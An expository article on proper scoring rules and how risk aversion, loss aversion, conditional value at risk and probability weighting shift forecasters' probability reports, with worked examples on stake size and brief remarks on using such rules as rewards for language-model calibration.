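# When risk attitudes stop distorting probability reports: small stakes, pooled questions and reward normalization

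## How a proper scoring rule works and how risk attitude shifts the report

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number of points. Someone who wants to know how likely an event is can ask a forecaster for a probability, wait for the outcome, and pay according to the score. Economists use such payments to elicit beliefs in experiments, and AI developers can use the same formulas as rewards when training language models to state their confidence. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster that wants the highest expected score does best by stating the probability it actually holds, but one that also cares about risk often does better by stating a different probability.

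Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports probability r. The outcome y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, and the forecaster's score is S(r, y). A scoring rule is proper if the honest report, r = p, maximizes the expected score for every belief p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

The most obvious scoring rule is not proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 by reporting those probabilities, but an average of 0.70 by reporting that sun is certain.

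The quadratic score, S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)², removes the temptation to exaggerate. Two lines of algebra are enough to see why:

Expected score = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else. The curve is also flat near its peak. A report that misses the belief by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01 points, and a miss of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0001. The incentive for honesty is therefore weak close to the belief, and a mild preference for safety can outweigh it.

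The other standard rule, the logarithmic score, gives ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. Unlike the quadratic score, it has no lower bound. As Neyman notes, a forecaster who gave probability zero to the outcome that then occurred scores minus infinity. Adding a constant to either rule, or multiplying it by a positive number, keeps it proper. The stake, k, is the multiplier that converts one question's score into money or reward.

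Both examples fit a general picture due to the statistician Leonard Savage (1971), in which an honest forecaster's expected score is plotted against its belief p. For a strictly proper rule the curve is strictly convex; for the quadratic score it is 1 − p(1 − p). The tangent to the curve at a report r gives the scores that r earns: its height at 0 is the score if the event fails to occur, and its height at 1 is the score if it occurs. A forecaster who believes p but reports r has an expected score equal to the tangent's height at p, which is below the curve unless r = p.

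### A forecaster who dislikes risk

The results above assume that the forecaster cares only about the average score. The usual way to relax this assumption is to use a utility function U, which assigns a value to every payoff. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the report with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by how likely it believes that outcome to be. If U is a straight line, the forecaster is risk neutral and the results still apply. If U flattens as payoffs rise, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and the forecaster is risk averse. If U steepens, the forecaster is risk seeking.

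Economists measure the curvature of a utility function U relative to its slope by absolute risk aversion, a = −U''/U'. Exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−ax), has the same a at every payoff, so a forecaster with this utility judges a given gamble the same way whether rich or poor.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives a simple example of how risk aversion can shift a report. An investor pays an analyst 100 times the quadratic score for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. The analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A risk-neutral analyst chooses the higher average, but a sufficiently risk-averse one prefers the certain 75.

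With exponential utility, the analyst values the two reports equally when 0.75e^(−93.75a) + 0.25e^(−43.75a) = e^(−75a), which gives a ≈ 0.023 per unit of money. A more risk-averse analyst prefers the report that pays 75 for certain. If the analyst counts money in hundreds, the same attitude has a ≈ 2.3. Neither report is the best one available to this analyst, so the table adds the best one and gives each report's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment that the analyst would value equally.

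| Report | Payoff on success | Payoff on failure | Expected payoff | Certainty equivalent at a = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 | 75.0 |
| 0.626 (best) | 86.0 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| 0.5 (safe) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The analyst gives up about 1.5 in expected payoff to halve the gap between the good and bad payoffs, from 50 to about 25. The investor who reads 0.626 cannot distinguish it from the honest report of a less optimistic analyst.

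### The odds formula

The figure 0.626 comes from a formula that holds for any smooth proper rule and any smooth utility function. In this formula, S₁(r) is the score if the event occurs, S₀(r) is the score if it does not, and a prime denotes the derivative with respect to r.

Start with properness. An honest report maximizes the expected score, so the slope of the expected score is zero there: pS₁'(p) + (1 − p)S₀'(p) = 0. This is true at every belief, so it remains true with r written in place of p, and rearranging gives

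S₁'(r) / [−S₀'(r)] = (1 − r)/r.

For the quadratic score the two slopes are 2(1 − r) and −2r, which fits.

Now bring in the utility function. The payoffs are X₁ = kS₁(r) and X₀ = kS₀(r), and the forecaster maximizes pU(X₁) + (1 − p)U(X₀). At the best report the slope is again zero. The factor k cancels from the slope, leaving

pU'(X₁)S₁'(r) + (1 − p)U'(X₀)S₀'(r) = 0.

Dividing through and substituting the ratio of slopes from the first step produces

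**r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × U'(X₁)/U'(X₀).**

The reported odds equal the believed odds times the ratio of marginal utilities, where marginal utility is the value of one extra unit of payoff. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The scoring rule affects this relationship only through the two payoffs it produces.

For the analyst, the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−a(X₁ − X₀)), and under the quadratic score the payoff gap X₁ − X₀ is 100(2r − 1). At r = 0.626 the ratio is about 0.56, which reduces the odds from 3 to about 1.68, equivalent to a probability of 0.626. Because r appears on both sides of the equation, the quadratic case needs a numerical search. Under the logarithmic score, the report can be calculated directly. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) shows that with exponential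 utility, the reported odds are the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + ak). At ak = 1, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of about 0.63.

The formula gives the direction of the shift. Suppose the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores do, so that a report above 1/2 pays more if the event occurs. The extra unit is then worth less to a risk-averse forecaster if the event occurs, so the ratio is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. For reports below 1/2, the ratio is above 1 and the reported odds are higher than the believed odds. Reports therefore move towards 1/2 from both sides, and only a belief of exactly 1/2 or complete certainty is reported unchanged. Reports move towards 1/2 only because the two payoffs are equal there. A bonus paid whenever the event occurs would leave the rule proper, but the payoffs would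 then be equal at a point below 1/2, and reports would move towards that point instead.

Risk seeking has the opposite effect and pushes reports towards 0 or 1, sometimes a long way. For a forecaster with belief 0.6, a quadratic score at stake 1 and the convex utility U(x) = e^(4x), the best report is about 0.987. The formula also holds at reports of about 0.035, which is a lower peak in expected utility, and 0.40, which is a trough. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, therefore adds a condition on curvature before treating a solution as a maximum for risk seekers. For risk-averse forecasters, the formula has only one solution, because its left side rises and its right side falls as r rises.

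### Who established what

According to Bickel, Winkler and Murphy analyzed quadratic and exponential utility functions under the quadratic score in 1970, for questions with two possible answers, and found that risk-averse assessors hedge towards equal probabilities while risk-seeking ones move towards 0 or 1. A year later, they calculated that an assessor with belief 0.9 should report about 0.64 under one quadratic utility function.

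Kadane and Winkler (1988, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) added a second source of distortion. An expert may already stand to gain or lose from the event, apart from any payment for the forecast. These outside stakes change the marginal utilities in the odds formula, so even an expert who thinks the event has a 50% chance can have reason to report a different probability. They also showed that, without outside stakes, the report approaches the expert's belief as the payments for the forecast approach zero.

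Earlier work had mostly examined particular scoring rules or utility functions, but Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved a general result for two outcomes. Under any smooth, symmetric, strictly proper rule, a risk-averse forecaster with a belief strictly between 1/2 and 1 reports a probability strictly between 1/2 and that belief. They also proved that a forecaster with higher absolute risk aversion at every payoff reports a probability closer to 1/2. Bickel had already published a version of the marginal-utility formula for any number of outcomes in 2007, covering the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores (the last is another standard proper rule).

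With three or more outcomes, the ratio between any two reported probabilities still moves towards 1, but a single probability can move past the equal share. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster with beliefs 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, a logarithmic score and ak = 1 reports about 0.347 for the first outcome, which is more than a third. This can mislead whoever acts on the forecast, because a more optimistic forecaster may report a higher probability of failure. For example, one forecaster might give two kinds of success and one kind of failure a third each, while another gives the first kind of success slightly more than 2/3, the second kind zero, and failure slightly less than 1/3. The second forecaster is more optimistic, but under the same score and risk attitude reports a failure probability of about 0.41, compared with 0.33 for the first. This reversal cannot happen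 in a yes/no question, where a higher belief always produces a higher report.

The shading can also hide other errors. When subjects' reports match observed frequencies, experimenters may conclude that the subjects hold accurate beliefs. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller raise the possibility that the subjects instead overreact badly to new information, and that risk aversion makes their reports less extreme than their beliefs. We cannot tell from the reports alone which explanation is correct.

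### Exact remedies and approximate ones

If the forecaster's utility function U is known, the payer can undo the distortion exactly by paying U⁻¹(S) instead of the score S, so that the forecaster's utility equals the original score. But risk attitudes are hard to measure and differ from person to person. The payer can instead pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Expected utility is linear in the probability of winning, so the curvature of U should no longer affect the report. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller report that the experimental evidence on whether lottery payments work this way is mixed.

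No rule with ordinary payments elicits the exact belief of every forecaster, whatever their risk attitude, either. Liu and Saona characterize the rules that are proper at every level of constant absolute risk aversion. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, such a rule either ignores the report or pays one fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. The second kind reveals only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 1/2. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a rule that allows some misreporting but limits it for every forecaster whose risk aversion is below a known bound.

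According to three further arguments, the distortion becomes negligible under the right conditions, even with the familiar scoring rule. The small-stakes argument is that any smooth utility function is nearly straight over a short enough range of payoffs, so the ratio of marginal utilities is close to 1 when little money or reward depends on each question. The pooling argument is that when one utility function applies to the combined score of many independent questions, good and bad luck largely cancel, so each report should be close to the risk-neutral one. The normalization argument concerns policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model to make its better-rewarded responses more likely. It is that the training algorithm re-centers and rescales rewards before using them, so the size of the reward and any risk attitude attached to it should have no effect.

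These arguments are easy to confuse because they involve the same few operations on a score, but the order of the operations matters. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions. If the utility function applies to each score before the scores are added, the objective is U(S₁) + … + U(S₁₀₀), where the subscripts now number the questions. Each report affects only one term, so it is exactly as distorted as it would be if the forecaster answered a single question. If the scores are added first, the objective is U(S₁ + … + S₁₀₀), and the forecaster faces the risk on each question together with the risk on all the others. Dividing a score by 100 before the utility function applies is the same as cutting the stake, while dividing the resulting utility by 100 doesn't change which report is best. So the order in which a payment scheme or training method scales, transforms, sums and normalizes scores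 needs to be known before any of the three arguments is applied to it.

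## Why small stakes shrink the distortion

Halving the stake halves the difference in expected payoff between any two reports, but it cuts the variance of each payoff to a quarter. A risk-averse forecaster weighs expected payoff against variance, so as the stake falls, variance matters less and the best report approaches the forecaster's belief.

With exponential utility and the quadratic score, the odds formula shows how fast this happens. The ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−ak(2r − 1)). Taking logarithms, and writing logit r for the logarithm of the odds r/(1 − r), gives

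**logit r = logit p − c(2r − 1), where c = a × k.**

The forecaster's risk aversion a and the stake k enter only through their product c, the scaled risk aversion. When c is small, r is close to p, so 2r − 1 is close to 2p − 1. A small change in a probability changes its logit by that change divided by p(1 − p). Therefore

r − p ≈ −c · p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, which approaches zero as the forecaster becomes certain. The factor 2p − 1 is the difference between the two possible scores for an honest report, and it is zero at p = 1/2. Their product is largest in magnitude, about 0.096, for beliefs near 0.21 and 0.79, so a belief of 0.8 is close to the worst case.

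| Scaled risk aversion c | Best report for p = 0.8 | Small-c approximation | Expected score lost, (r − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7990 | 0.7990 | 0.0000009 |
| 0.1 | 0.7905 | 0.7904 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.704 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.558 | −0.16 | 0.059 |

At c = 10 the approximation is useless because it gives a negative probability, but at c = 0.1 and below it is accurate to about three decimal places. In that range, dividing c by ten divides the distortion by ten and the loss in expected score by a hundred.

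The peak value also limits the distortion at every c. For a belief above 1/2, the exact distortion is c(2r − 1) times x(1 − x) for some probability x between r and p. Since x is at least r, and r is at least 1/2, x(1 − x) is no larger than r(1 − r). The distortion is therefore at most c · r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is at most about 0.096c. By symmetry, the same limit applies below 1/2. Keeping c below about 0.10 therefore keeps every report within 0.01 of the belief.

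The analyst in the previous section, who reported 0.626 for a belief of 0.75, had a c of about 2.3. The same analyst would report about 0.730 if the stake were 10 instead of 100, and about 0.748 if it were 1.

### Small stakes and low risk aversion are the same thing

Liu and Saona point out that the numerical value of a depends on the unit of money. Counting money in hundreds changed the analyst's a from 0.023 to 2.3 without changing the analyst's preferences.

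The stake k is the amount paid per point of score. A forecaster with exponential utility and risk aversion a who receives k times the score S has utility −e^(−akS), the same as a forecaster with risk aversion ak who receives S itself. A forecaster with a = 2 at a stake of 0.05 therefore makes the same reports as one with a = 0.1 at a stake of 1. The payer cannot change a forecaster's attitude to risk, but can set the forecaster's risk aversion per point by choosing the stake.

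Bickel expresses the same quantity in terms of risk tolerance, 1/a, which is an amount of money. In these terms, c is the stake divided by the forecaster's risk tolerance, and a stake is small if that ratio is small. Ten dollars is a small stake for someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 but a large one for someone with a risk tolerance of $10.

Exponential utility is convenient, but the small-c formula holds for any smooth utility function, with a measured at the forecaster's current wealth, because the ratio of marginal utilities at two nearby payoffs is approximately 1 − a × (payoff gap). The formula requires a to stay finite and roughly fixed as the stake falls. Some risk criteria ignore scale altogether, and under these a smaller stake does not change the report.

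### One stake for many forecasters

A payer rarely knows a forecaster's risk aversion, but may be willing to assume that it lies below some ceiling. Chambers and colleagues prove that for any proper scoring rule, any such ceiling and any tolerance, there is a single positive multiplier at which every forecaster with exponential utility and risk aversion below the ceiling reports within that tolerance of their belief, whatever the belief is. The result covers any finite number of outcomes and measures error as the largest gap between reported and believed probability over all events.

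Their proof replaces the forecaster's problem with an equivalent one. Let V(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q, which is the convex curve in Savage's picture. Let R(q‖p) be the relative entropy of q with respect to the belief p, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes/no question it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which is zero only at q = p. The best report is the q that minimizes

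k · V(q) + R(q‖p)/a.

Imagining an opponent helps explain why the forecaster's best report minimizes an expression containing the expected score. A forecaster with exponential utility values a gamble as if an opponent could replace the belief p with other probabilities q to lower the expected payment, but had to pay the forecaster R(q‖p)/a for doing so. The forecaster picks a report to guard against the worst q. Because the rule is proper, the forecaster's best reply to any q is to report q, which earns k · V(q) on average. The opponent therefore chooses the q that minimizes k · V(q) + R(q‖p)/a.

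For the quadratic score, V(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives k(2q − 1) + (logit q − logit p)/a = 0, which is the formula at the start of this section. The first term pulls the report towards 1/2, where V is lowest, and the second pulls it towards the belief p. Lowering the stake weakens the first term and lowering the risk aversion strengthens the second, so either change brings the report closer to the belief.

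The rest of the proof takes three steps. Chambers and colleagues first show that the relative entropy between report and belief never decreases as a rises, so a bound for the most risk-averse forecaster allowed also holds for all the others. They then show that this relative entropy falls steadily to zero as the multiplier shrinks. Because it varies continuously with the belief, and the set of possible beliefs is closed and bounded, the convergence is uniform, so one multiplier works for every belief. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, a small relative entropy implies a small gap between the reported and believed probabilities.

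The theorem guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists but does not give its size. For a rule with bounded payments, the same ingredients supply one. Since the best report r minimizes the expression, it does at least as well as q = p would, so R(r‖p) ≤ c[V(p) − V(r)]. Let D be the largest difference between the scores that a single report can earn under different outcomes. By convexity, V(p) − V(r) is at most D|r − p|. Pinsker's inequality puts R(r‖p) at 2(r − p)² or more. Combining these,

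|r − p| ≤ cD/2.

For the quadratic score on a yes/no question, D is 1, so this limit is c/2, about five times looser than the 0.096c found above. But it holds for every bounded proper rule, and for any number of outcomes if |r − p| is the largest gap over all events. So under every such rule, the distortion shrinks at least in proportion to the stake.

Suppose a payer assumes that nobody's risk aversion exceeds 0.05 per dollar and wants reports under the quadratic score to be within 0.01 of the forecaster's belief. The sharper limit then requires 0.096 × 0.05 × k ≤ 0.01, so the stake k can be at most about $2. Without a ceiling on risk aversion, no stake would guarantee this accuracy, because at any fixed k a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster with a belief of 0.8 reports close to 1/2.

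### Quadratic and logarithmic scores

Under the logarithmic score, the payoff gap is k · logit r instead of k(2r − 1), and the formula from the previous section becomes logit r = logit p/(1 + c). Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note that lowering the multiplier reduces the effect of risk aversion here too. By the same reasoning as before, the distortion is about −c · p(1 − p) · logit p for small c and never exceeds 0.224c. It is largest for beliefs near 0.18 and 0.82.

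Small absolute errors can still be large in relative terms. At c = 0.1, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.999 reports about 0.998. But the odds fall from 999 to about 530, and the reported chance that the event does not occur is almost twice the believed chance. With a belief of 0.999999, it is about three and a half times the believed chance. In general, under the logarithmic rule, the reported odds equal the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + c), so the ratio of believed to reported odds grows without limit as the belief approaches certainty.

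Under the quadratic score, the report distorts the odds by a factor of at most e^c, because 2r − 1 is at most 1. At c = 0.1, a belief of 0.999, which is odds of 999, becomes a report with odds of about 904. Someone who multiplies the small reported probability of a disaster by a very large loss would overestimate the expected loss by about 10% under the quadratic score and by 87% under the logarithmic one.

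The quadratic score is less distorted near certainty, but it rewards precision there much less. A forecaster who believes 0.999 and reports 0.99 loses 0.00008 points on average under the quadratic score and 0.0067 under the logarithmic score, about 80 times as much.

Which rule distorts reports less overall depends on how their stakes are made comparable. Bickel sets the payments so that both rules pay the same for a correct report of certainty and the same for a report of 1/2. For yes/no questions, this makes the quadratic stake 2.8 times the logarithmic one. When the difference between those two payments is a tenth of the forecaster's risk tolerance, the largest distortion is about 0.030 under the logarithmic rule and 0.036 under the quadratic. The logarithmic rule distorts less for reports between about 0.10 and 0.90 and more outside that range. Bickel recommends the logarithmic rule but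 notes that the ranking does not hold under every normalization.

Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that the quadratic rule minimizes deviations from truthfulness for exponential utility and for utility with constant relative risk aversion. The two findings need not conflict. If the stakes are instead set so that a small error lowers the expected payoff equally under both rules when the belief is 1/2, the quadratic stake is only twice the logarithmic one, and the payoff gaps are 2(2r − 1) and logit r. The first is smaller at every report above 1/2, so the quadratic rule now distorts less at every belief except 1/2 and certainty. Claims that one of these rules resists risk aversion better therefore mean little unless the scaling is known.

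Bickel thinks the distortion is a minor problem in practice with either rule. He supposes that people cannot assess their own beliefs more finely than 0.03. Under the logarithmic rule, the distortion stays below that if the stake is less than about 14% of the forecaster's risk tolerance for a question with two possible answers, or about 7.5% for one with four. For a risk tolerance of $10,000, these limits are $1,400 and $750, far more than an experiment is likely to pay. His conclusion depends heavily on the $10,000 figure. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which subjects showed significant risk aversion over small gambles. For a subject with a risk tolerance of $20, the limit for two answers would be $2.80.

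### What small stakes cost

Lowering the stake brings reports closer to beliefs, but it also gives the forecaster less reason to report carefully. Under the quadratic score, a report 0.1 away from the forecaster's belief costs them a dollar on average at a stake of $100, but only a cent at a stake of $1. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge the limit of this in a footnote: reports converge on the belief as the stake approaches zero, but at zero every report is equally good, so the belief is no longer the unique best report.

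Forming a good belief also takes effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) judge a scoring rule by how much a forecaster gains from the effort of refining a prior belief. For the quadratic score and a risk-neutral forecaster, this gain equals the stake times the variance of the informed belief. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst starts at 1/2, and research would move the belief to either 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16. If the research takes effort the analyst values at $1, the stake has to be at least $16. Below that, the analyst skips the research and reports 1/2.

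Now suppose the analyst is mildly risk averse, with a = 0.01 per dollar. At a stake of $16, c is 0.16, and the analyst reports an informed belief of 0.75 as about 0.735. At a stake of $1, risk aversion would shift the report of that belief by only 0.001, but the analyst does no research and so has no informed belief to report. The smaller stake avoids an error of 0.015 but leaves the report 0.25 away from what research would have shown.

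Under Liu and Saona's rescaling, narrowing the range of payments by a factor of ten divides the scaled risk aversion by ten, but it also cuts the highest cost at which the analyst is willing to do the research by a factor of about ten. A different rule can motivate more effort with the same range of payments. In their example, a rule that reveals only which side of 1/2 the belief is on, with payments of 1 and 0, makes the research worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral analyst, compared with 0.0625 under the quadratic score.

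Other motives can pull on a report even when the belief is already formed. A forecaster may want to look decisive, or to please a client who hopes for good news. Suppose that raising the report from 0 to 1 would be worth an extra m dollars to the forecaster, in equal steps along the way. A risk-neutral forecaster then maximizes mr − k(r − p)², and the best report is

r = p + m/(2k).

This distortion is inversely proportional to the stake, whereas the distortion from risk aversion is proportional to it. With a belief of 0.8, a = 0.01 per dollar and a motive worth 10 cents in all, the two effects have these sizes:

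| Stake | Shift from risk aversion | Shift from the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| $7 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| $100 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

If both effects push the report the same way, the total distortion is smallest at a stake of about $7, where the two effects are equal. Cutting the stake further increases the distortion. The same tradeoff applies in training if another part of a model's reward favours higher stated probabilities regardless of accuracy, because reducing the weight on the probability score increases the relative influence of that other part.

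The payer can estimate the risk distortion from an assumed value of a, but m and the cost of effort are usually harder to know. People also misreport for reasons that neither formula captures. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied the binarized scoring rule, a form of the lottery payment that should make risk attitude irrelevant. They found that telling subjects about the incentives increased deviations from truthful reporting.

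For a forecaster with a known belief and no other motives, small stakes reduce the distortion by an amount that is easy to calculate, but the gain is limited. Once c is down to about 0.1, risk aversion shifts a quadratic-score report by less than 0.01. A further tenfold cut in the stake therefore removes less than 0.01 of error, while also reducing the penalty for carelessness tenfold.

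## When smaller stakes do not help

The small-stakes argument assumes that the forecaster's utility function is smooth at its current position, and that the forecaster has nothing to gain or lose from the event apart from the payment for the forecast. If either assumption fails, the report can remain far from the belief however small the stake is. In the main examples below, the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.8 and would report 0.799 under exponential utility with scaled risk aversion c = 0.01.

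### Losses that count more than gains

Many people dislike losing a dollar more than they like gaining one, which is called loss aversion. A loss-averse forecaster compares each payoff with a reference point and gives extra weight to any shortfall. Suppose shortfalls count double and the reference point is 0.75, which a report of 1/2 is certain to earn under the quadratic score.

A report above 1/2 scores more than 0.75 if the event occurs and less if it does not, so the forecaster maximizes

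p · k[S₁(r) − 0.75] + 2(1 − p) · k[S₀(r) − 0.75].

A risk-neutral forecaster would have the same objective if it gave the event a weight of p and its not happening a weight of 2(1 − p). Because the scoring rule is proper, the best report has odds of p/[2(1 − p)], which is half the believed odds. A belief of 0.8 has odds of 4, so the reported odds are 2 and the report is 0.667. The stake k multiplies the whole objective, so it does not change the best report.

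If the forecaster believes the odds are 2 or less, halving them gives 1 or less, so the forecaster has no reason to report above 1/2. The same holds for the odds against the event, so every belief between 1/3 and 2/3 leads to a report of exactly 1/2. Under exponential utility, a payer who knows the forecaster's risk aversion can work out the belief from the report, but here a payer who sees a report of 1/2 can tell only that the belief lies in that range.

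Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, reach the same reports without fixing the reference point at 0.75. In their model the forecaster compares its score with its own expectation E, which must equal the value of the gamble when judged against E. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and gains and losses are otherwise linear, then for reports above 1/2 this requires p(S₁ − E) = λ(1 − p)(E − S₀). E is therefore an average of the two scores with weights in the ratio p to λ(1 − p), and the report that maximizes E has odds equal to the believed odds divided by λ. In their example λ is 2.4, the belief is 0.7 and the scores run from −3 to 1, with 0 for a report of 1/2. An honest report is worth −0.17 to the forecaster, a report of 0.6 is worth −0.05, and a report of 1/2 is worth 0. They also prove that multiplying all payments by a positive number, or adding a fixed fee, does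 not change the best report.

This conclusion depends on the reference point moving with the stake. Suppose instead that the forecaster always compares its payment with $7.50. At a stake of $10, this corresponds to a score of 0.75, and the forecaster reports 0.667. At a stake of $5, every possible payment is a loss, so all of them count double and the forecaster reports 0.8. At $25, an honest report pays $24 or $9, both gains, and the forecaster again reports 0.8. Loss aversion therefore distorts the report only if the possible payments fall on both sides of the reference point.

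In 1990, Segal and Spivak gave a general description of the difference between a kink and a smooth curve, using the risk premium, the amount a person would give up to avoid a gamble with an average payoff of zero. The premium shrinks with the square of the gamble's size under second-order risk aversion, which a smooth curve produces, but only in proportion to the size under first-order risk aversion, which a kink produces. For an even chance of winning or losing $1, a person with exponential utility and a = 0.01 per dollar has a premium of half a cent, and for a 10-cent gamble the premium is a hundredth of that. A person who weights losses twice as heavily as gains has a premium of 25 cents for the $1 gamble and 2.5 cents for the 10-cent gamble.

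The distinction also explains the reports of exactly 1/2. Moving a report from 1/2 to 1/2 + d, for some small d, raises the forecaster's expected score by about (2p − 1)d. A second-order premium grows with d², so a small enough move is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/2. If losses count twice, the move changes the forecaster's valuation by about p · d − 2(1 − p) · d = (3p − 2)d, which is positive only when p is above 2/3.

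A concave utility function over wealth can also have kinks, but at no more than countably many wealth levels, and a forecaster's wealth would rarely be at one of them. With loss aversion, the kink is always at the forecaster's current wealth.

A payer who knows how heavily the forecaster weighs losses can adjust the scoring rule to compensate. Offerman and Palley do this by dividing every negative score by a factor L. If L = λ and nothing else distorts the report, the forecaster reports its belief. For the forecaster above, the payer would halve the losses. A smaller stake reduces gains and losses by the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change.

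### Criteria that ignore scale

Conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance, is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, the forecaster considers only the worse half of the probability. If the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.8 and reports more than 1/2, that half consists of the 0.2 probability that the event does not occur and 0.3 out of the 0.8 probability that it does. These make up 40% and 60% of the half, so the forecaster reports 0.6, as a risk-neutral forecaster with a belief of 0.6 would.

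For any belief p above 1/2, the best report is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (1 − p)/α, whatever the stake. At α = 0.5, the forecaster reports 1/2 for every belief between 0.25 and 0.75. At α = 0.05, that range widens to 0.025 to 0.975, and the forecaster reports a belief of 0.99 as 0.8.

Conditional value at risk is a scale-free risk criterion, meaning that it ranks gambles the same way when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. Under a scoring rule, each possible report is a gamble, and changing the stake multiplies all the payoffs by the same number. The best report under a scale-free criterion is therefore the same at a stake of one cent as at a stake of $100.

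Small differences in a criterion can determine whether it is scale-free. A forecaster who values a payment at its mean minus a quarter of its standard deviation reports 0.7 for a belief of 0.8 at every stake, because the mean and standard deviation both shrink in proportion to the stake. If the forecaster subtracts a multiple of the variance instead, the report approaches 0.8 as the stake falls.

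Even with a smooth utility function, shrinking the stake may not reduce the distortion if the forecaster applies the function to the payment alone. With U(x) = √x and the quadratic score, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.737 at any stake. The absolute risk aversion a of this function is 1/(2x), so halving all the payments doubles a and leaves c unchanged. If the forecaster instead applies the same square root to $1,000 of wealth plus the payment, a stake of $1 gives a c of about 0.0005, and the distortion is less than 0.0001.

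Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, call risk neutrality an acceptable assumption for computational agents, since designers can program them to be risk neutral. But a designer can also program an agent to maximize conditional value at risk, and shrinking its payoffs would then not make its reports any less distorted.

### Probability weighting

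In expected-utility theory, utility can be a curved function of the payoff, but each outcome is weighted by its probability. Rank-dependent utility, which grew out of evidence that people's choices violate expected utility, transforms the probabilities too. In a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the better outcome gets a decision weight of w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). For a pessimist, w(p) is below p.

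Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, derive the best report of such a forecaster for any bounded proper rule. They generalize an analysis of the quadratic score by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*. For reports that pay more if the event occurs, the result is the odds formula with the decision weight in place of the belief:

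r/(1 − r) = w(p)/[1 − w(p)] × U'(X₁)/U'(X₀).

If the utility function is smooth at the forecaster's wealth, then as the stake shrinks, the report approaches w(p), or 1/2 if w(p) is below 1/2.

One of their illustrations combines the weighting function w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.65] with square-root utility, and a belief of 0.8 then produces a report of about 0.64. With the same weighting and linear utility, the report is 0.69. So if the forecaster's utility is curved over wealth, lowering the stake can raise the report from 0.64 to 0.69 but no further.

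Several other attitudes fit the same formula with their own decision weights. The weight for conditional value at risk is 1 − (1 − p)/α, or zero if that is negative, and the weight for the forecaster who counts losses twice is p/[p + 2(1 − p)]. Kothiyal and colleagues note that the formula also covers people who have no single probability in mind. For example, a forecaster may think the probability lies anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and judge each report by the least favourable value in that range. This forecaster reports 0.7 at every stake. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the report is 1/2.

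| Attitude to risk | Report for p = 0.8 as the stake approaches zero | Beliefs that produce a report of exactly 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | 0.80 | 1/2 only |
| Probability weighting, as above | 0.69 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Losses count twice | 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Paying U⁻¹(S) exactly cancels a known utility function, but a rank-dependent forecaster paid this way still reports its decision weights. Carvalho and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this by Carvalho.

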